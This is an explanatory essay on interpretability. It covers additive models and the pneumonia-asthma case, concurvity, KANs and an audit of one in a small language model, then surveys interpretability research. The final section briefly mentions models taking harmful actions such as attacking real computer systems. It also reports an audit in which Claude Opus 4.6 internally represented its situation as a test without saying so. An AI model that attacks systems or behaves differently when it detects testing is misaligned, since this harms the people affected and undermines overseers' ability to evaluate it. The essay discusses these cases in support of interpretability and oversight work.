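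Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 single-input terms and 10 pairwise terms to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it. The model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this dataset it was readable without being less accurate.

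An analyst can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This may not remove all of the misleading effect. For example, asthmatic patients often wheeze, and wheezing is another input, so the wheezing term may contain part of it.

The case is good evidence for readable models in general, but weaker evidence for curves in particular. The rules revealed the problem first, and the negative weight for asthma was also visible in the logistic regression. Recognizing the problem in the plot required knowing that asthma is dangerous. An equally misleading effect that looked medically plausible would probably have gone unnoticed.

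### What the model does and what causes what

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, 25% would die if doctors sent them home, and 11% of other patients die. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the records include the 5% and 11% death rates but not the 25% rate. A model that gives asthmatic patients a lower risk then describes the records correctly, and its predictions stay accurate as long as hospitals treat asthma the same way. But those predictions are wrong for deciding whether to send a patient home, which is the decision the model was supposed to support.

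The curves show what the model computes, but not what would happen if somebody changed an input or a treatment. Caruana and colleagues say their model is not causal and leave medical experts to infer the causes.

Each part of the formula depends on one input, but a column in a table can reflect much more than the quantity it is named after. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen usually means that nobody measured it or that doctors assumed it was normal. The curve shows a lower risk at zero, probably because doctors rarely order the test for patients who look healthy. Heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and the data contain no rates between 40 and 120, yet the curve still shows a risk throughout that range. Caruana and colleagues discovered the gap because the curve looked odd, and they recommend showing the distribution of the data next to each curve.

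### Whether people can read the curves

Lou and colleagues wrote in 2013 that previous studies had shown users can interpret additive models. Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of linear models. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

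In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used the plots of an additive model and of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Many trusted the plots too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The participants were professionals, so these difficulties are unlikely to be limited to beginners. Neither study tested doctors examining a model of their own patients, as in the pneumonia case, where background knowledge might help more.

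The number of curves matters too. Caruana and colleagues would show all the terms of a model with fewer than 100, such as the 56 in the pneumonia model. But their model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has 4,456 terms. For that model, they displayed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, rather than trying to examine every term.

The patient's 93% predicted probability of returning corresponds to log-odds of 2.63, and the average rate of 8.9% to −2.32, a difference of 4.95. These six terms add up to 1.49, only about 30% of that difference. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and estimate that fewer than 100 are typically relevant to a patient. The 4,456 terms are still the whole model, as the third premise requires, but a reader is unlikely to take them all in.

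### Concurvity: curves that cancel each other

Suppose a table lists the floor area of each house twice, once from a surveyor (x₁) and once from the tax office (x₂), and the two figures never differ by more than 1 square metre. The price, in thousands, is exactly 3x₁. For any number k, the additive model

(3 + k)x₁ − kx₂

equals 3x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂), so it is wrong by at most the size of k. The last column gives the prediction for a new house whose 20-square-metre extension is missing from the tax records, so that x₁ = 120 and x₂ = 100:

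| k | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Largest error in the data | Prediction for the new house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 330 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| 7 | 10 | −7 | 7 | 500 |

For a 100-square-metre house worth 300, even an error of 7 is only about 2%, which ordinary noise in prices could hide. Yet someone reading the last model's plots would conclude that a larger area in the tax records makes a house cheaper. Each plot describes its own model correctly, but the data do not determine which model is right.

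Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of curves g₁, …, g_d and a constant c₀, not all zero, such that

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d) = 0

at every data point. Adding these curves to a fitted model changes its plots but none of its predictions on the data.

Checking the inputs for correlation does not always reveal this problem. Siems and colleagues take x₁ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and set x₂ = |x₁|. The two inputs are uncorrelated, because x₂ is equally large for positive and negative x₁. But a curve for x₁ can equal |x₁|, which duplicates x₂ exactly. When the researchers trained a NAM to predict x₂ from both inputs, the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

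Cancellation can also occur between curves of the same input. NeuralProphet, a forecasting model, adds a daily pattern and a weekly pattern, each made of waves. The seventh weekly wave repeats every 24 hours, like the first daily one, so one pattern can contain any amount of this wave if the other cancels it. The default settings avoid this by allowing only three weekly waves, which makes the fit poorer. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves in each pattern, the fit improved, but the two patterns contained rapid oscillations that mostly cancelled out.

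Their remedy adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the absolute correlation between the outputs of two curves, averaged over all pairs of curves. A penalty of moderate strength removed nearly all the measured concurvity in their simulated examples without making predictions noticeably worse. The number of correlations to compute grows with the square of the number of inputs, and is 1,035 for the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data.

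The penalty makes the plots clearer, but it cannot recover information that the data lack. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical inputs, the penalised model tended to use only one, which varied between random starts. When the correlation was 0.9, the model used the true cause more often. The penalty can also do harm when two correlated inputs both matter. If floor area and number of rooms both raise the price and have a correlation of 0.8, their true contributions are correlated too, and the penalty pushes the model away from them.

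Spline models with fixed smoothing don't have random starts, but noise in a few prices can still determine which of these curves they fit.

### Curves that average over an interaction

If the true function contains an interaction that the model leaves out, the single-input curves average over it. Suppose a drug lowers a risk score by 1 for men and raises it by 1 for women, and doctors prescribe it equally often to both. An additive model fitted to data from a hospital with equal numbers of men and women estimates that the drug has no effect. If 80% of the hospital's patients are men, the model estimates that the drug lowers the score by 0.6. Neither estimate is right for any patient, and they differ only because the proportion of men differs.

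The pneumonia data contain a reversal of this kind. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest and then declines, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. A model without pairs has only one age curve for both groups. Patients without cancer, the larger group, would mostly determine that curve, so the model could seriously underestimate the risk of a young patient with cancer.

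When inputs are correlated, a missing interaction can also change the shape of a curve. For example, the best additive fit to the product x₁x₂ of two correlated normal inputs contains a parabola in each input. But for any fixed x₂, the product is a straight line in x₁, so the parabola doesn't describe how the product changes with x₁ in any individual case.

Plots of one input at a time have a similar problem in dense networks, because their shape can depend on the values at which the analyst holds the other inputs. For the four houses, the plot for size rises by 50 if the house is at the edge of town and by 150 if it is in the centre. Di Cecco found that these plots become well defined only after the mixed-difference penalty has reduced the interactions. A nearly additive network also makes SHAP easier to interpret. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg proved that a standard version of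 SHAP recovers an additive model's own curves, even when the inputs depend on each other.

Adding pair terms corrects the averaging if the missing interactions involve only two inputs each, but it leaves more plots to combine and requires purification.

### Curves that absorb complexity

The age curve in the pneumonia model is flat up to 50, then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars from the variation between the resulting curves. The bars are fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real. Many patients in the 1990s would have retired at about 65, which could have changed their activity, their insurance or how soon they saw a doctor. The bars at 86 are wider, so that jump could be an artifact, though doctors might also treat patients over 85 differently. The drop above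 100 is probably overfitting, because the data include very few patients that old.

Caruana and colleagues point out that boosted trees probably contain similar jumps that nobody notices. A plot lets people question these jumps, but answering their questions takes other data or medical knowledge.

In extreme cases, a curve can contain nearly everything a model has learned and still be uninformative. Suppose a table of 1,000 houses gives each house a unique parcel number. A curve with a step for every parcel reproduces all 1,000 prices exactly. The model is additive and has only one part, but its plot is just a list of prices. Longitude with enough decimal places would work almost as well. The fractal inner functions in Kolmogorov's theorem go further by encoding several inputs in a single number.

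Smoother curves or fewer steps prevent this, but they can also remove real jumps. For the pneumonia project, doctors had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as 76 to 79 for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their pairwise model on these ranges instead of the raw measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression.

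### What nesting does to the argument

In a KAN with hidden layers, only the curves in the first layer take an original input directly. Every later curve takes a sum of the outputs of earlier curves. For example, the KAN that multiplies two numbers consists of three straight lines and three parabolas. Each plot is easy to read, but the reader has to combine the six functions algebraically to see that the network computes a product.

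With more layers, a KAN can be far more complicated than its parts. The tent-shaped function T(z) = 1 − |2z − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. A KAN with one node per layer can apply T ten times in a row. Its output then rises and falls 512 times, and a change of 1/1,024 in the input can move it from 0 to 1. All ten plots are identical and simple, but nobody could estimate the output from them by eye.

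Two nested models can also make the same predictions with different plots. If we double the height of all the curves that enter a hidden node and stretch the curves that leave it to twice their width, both sets of plots change but the output does not. A reader therefore can't interpret the height of a curve inside a KAN without knowing how the next layer uses it.

### An audit of 884,736 curves

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested the idea on a language model. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately and are usually dense networks. Alves and Vicente replaced the feed-forward layers of a six-layer model with spline KANs. Each KAN has one curve for every pairing of its 384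 inputs and 384 outputs, which makes 147,456 curves per KAN and 884,736 in total. They trained the model, which has about 10 million parameters, on 60,000 short conversations in which a fish answers questions.

Alves and Vicente reconstructed every curve and measured it at 200 points. Only 0.4% of the curves were nearly inactive, and 87.8% differed noticeably from a straight line. Two further results seemed encouraging. In every layer, four basic shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves. Of the 50 most active curves in each layer, more than 93% closely matched one of six simple formulas, usually a cubic polynomial.

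The first of these results is not evidence of what the model learned. Each spline had a grid of only two intervals, so every curve was a combination of the same five bumps and one fixed function. Four shapes cover nearly all the variation among such curves whatever their coefficients, and Alves and Vicente found the same 99.9% in an untrained network with random weights. The formulas are better evidence, since they matched only about 63% of the most active curves in an untrained network.

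Both results depended on the coarse grid:

| Grid intervals | Validation loss | Variation covered by four shapes | Most active curves that match a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

Alves and Vicente consider the losses in the first three rows comparable and attribute the decline to the greater flexibility of the splines. They exclude the last row because that model never trained properly. But the gap between 0.288 and 0.371 is not small for this task, since losses across the architectures they tested differed by only about 0.01. Poorer training may therefore explain some of the decline. The coarse grid had both the lowest loss and the simplest curves, so in this experiment the simpler curves did not make the model less accurate than those with finer grids.

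The audit was useful for pruning. Removing the least active 20% to 25% of the curves raised the loss by less than 0.005, while removing a random 10% raised it more than removing the least active 30%. But Alves and Vicente could prune a dense model almost as well by ranking its hidden units by activity. Removing the least active 30% raised the loss by 0.008 in the KAN and 0.011 in the dense model.

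They also compared KANs with dense layers on BabyLM, a standard collection of about 10 million words for training small language models. In the main test, the model has to identify the grammatical sentence in each of 59,875 pairs. Over ten random seeds, the best KAN variants and two strong dense baselines all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%. One KAN variant beat the ordinary dense model by 0.7 points, but the ordinary dense model did best on a supplementary test. Dense layers did better in two larger experiments, with about 125 million and 286 million parameters, when both models trained for the same number of steps.

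The KANs that performed about as well as the dense models share one activation function among groups of units and otherwise use ordinary weighted sums, unlike the kind that Alves and Vicente audited. The spline KAN gives a reader the most to inspect because it has a separate curve on every connection. It scored about 59% on a smaller version of the grammar test, roughly four points below the dense models, and took about twice as long to generate text in the fish model.

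Measuring every curve is also much easier than understanding how the curves work together. At ten seconds per plot, a person would need about 2,460 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to look at each curve once. That person would then know how each of 384 numbers contributes to each of 384 others, but not what any of them represents. More than eight trillion routes lead from one input of the first feed-forward layer to one output of the last, even without counting the attention layers. Alves and Vicente say that claims about which parts cause a behaviour would require separate experiments that intervene on the model.

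### Several explanations of one small network

A network that keeps its interactions may not have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this question with a dense network trained to compute XOR, which is small enough to search exhaustively. An explanation had to state which combination of logic gates the network uses and where each gate is in the network. One strategy finds a part of the network that produces the behaviour and then interprets it. The other lists possible algorithms and then looks for them in the network. Together, they produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

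The earlier ReLU network for XOR, max{0, x₁ + x₂} − 2·max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1}, shows how this can happen. On the four possible inputs, its second hidden unit equals AND. The first equals 0, 1, 1 and 2, which we can describe as a count of the ones or as OR plus AND. The network can therefore be described as computing "the count minus twice AND" or "OR minus AND", and both descriptions fit the value of every unit on all four inputs.

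A table with four rows gives this network's complete behaviour, but how the network computes it is uncertain. An additive model avoids this uncertainty if all combinations of inputs occur, because its centred curves are then unique and there are no intermediate steps to explain. The uncertainty remains for a KAN with hidden layers, which can compute the product of x and y from the square of x + y or from the square of x − y, using different curves in each case.

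*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against. Alves and Vicente's untrained network was a test of this kind, and it ruled out one of their two most striking results.

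### Making interactions readable

Some researchers try to make interactions easier to read instead of removing them. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, (w·x)(v·x), and applies no other activation. Every output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs,

Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

and an analyst can calculate the table B directly from the weights. It lists every pair interaction and its strength. Standard linear algebra also rewrites the sum as Σₖ λₖ(uₖ·x)², where each uₖ is a direction in the input space and λₖ is its importance. For the product x₁x₂, the directions are the sum and the difference of the inputs, as in projection pursuit. Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a few directions often capture most of what such a layer does in image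 classifiers and small language models.

A table of coefficients for pairs of inputs describes a single bilinear layer exactly. Each additional layer doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together, so six layers can multiply up to 64, and a table of pairs cannot describe the result. Even a single layer with 384 inputs has 73,920 different coefficients for each output.

Weight-sparse transformers instead limit each unit to a few connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the right quotation mark. The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow from input to output. A reader can therefore study how the parts combine,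 which the audit of KAN curves does not explain. But sparser models are less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Ordinary dense layers may also be more readable than researchers used to think. A common view was that most hidden units respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one large language model that about 90% of its units have one main job in each direction of firing, but notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another large model and found that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each unit they studied, and a second model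 used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire in a passage.

That accuracy is for telling passages that activate the unit from random text, which is easier than telling them from closely related text. In a more demanding test, replacing a unit with a simulation based on its description recovered 73% of the damage from removing the unit. Each of these units depends on thousands of numbers, so a part can have a short description even if it has many inputs. But the description is only approximate, whereas a curve in an additive model is exact.

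### Giving up on complete explanations

Some leading research groups no longer treat a complete explanation of large language models as their main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to decompose networks into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proven difficult and partial answers are needed more urgently. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Investigators also need to find out why models have taken harmful actions, such as attacking real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic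 Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a recent method for translating a model's internal state into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one to turn a list of internal numbers into text and the other to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain much of the information in the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

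Such a text can describe a state that depends on thousands of interacting inputs, which no set of single-variable curves could do. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the text need not be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
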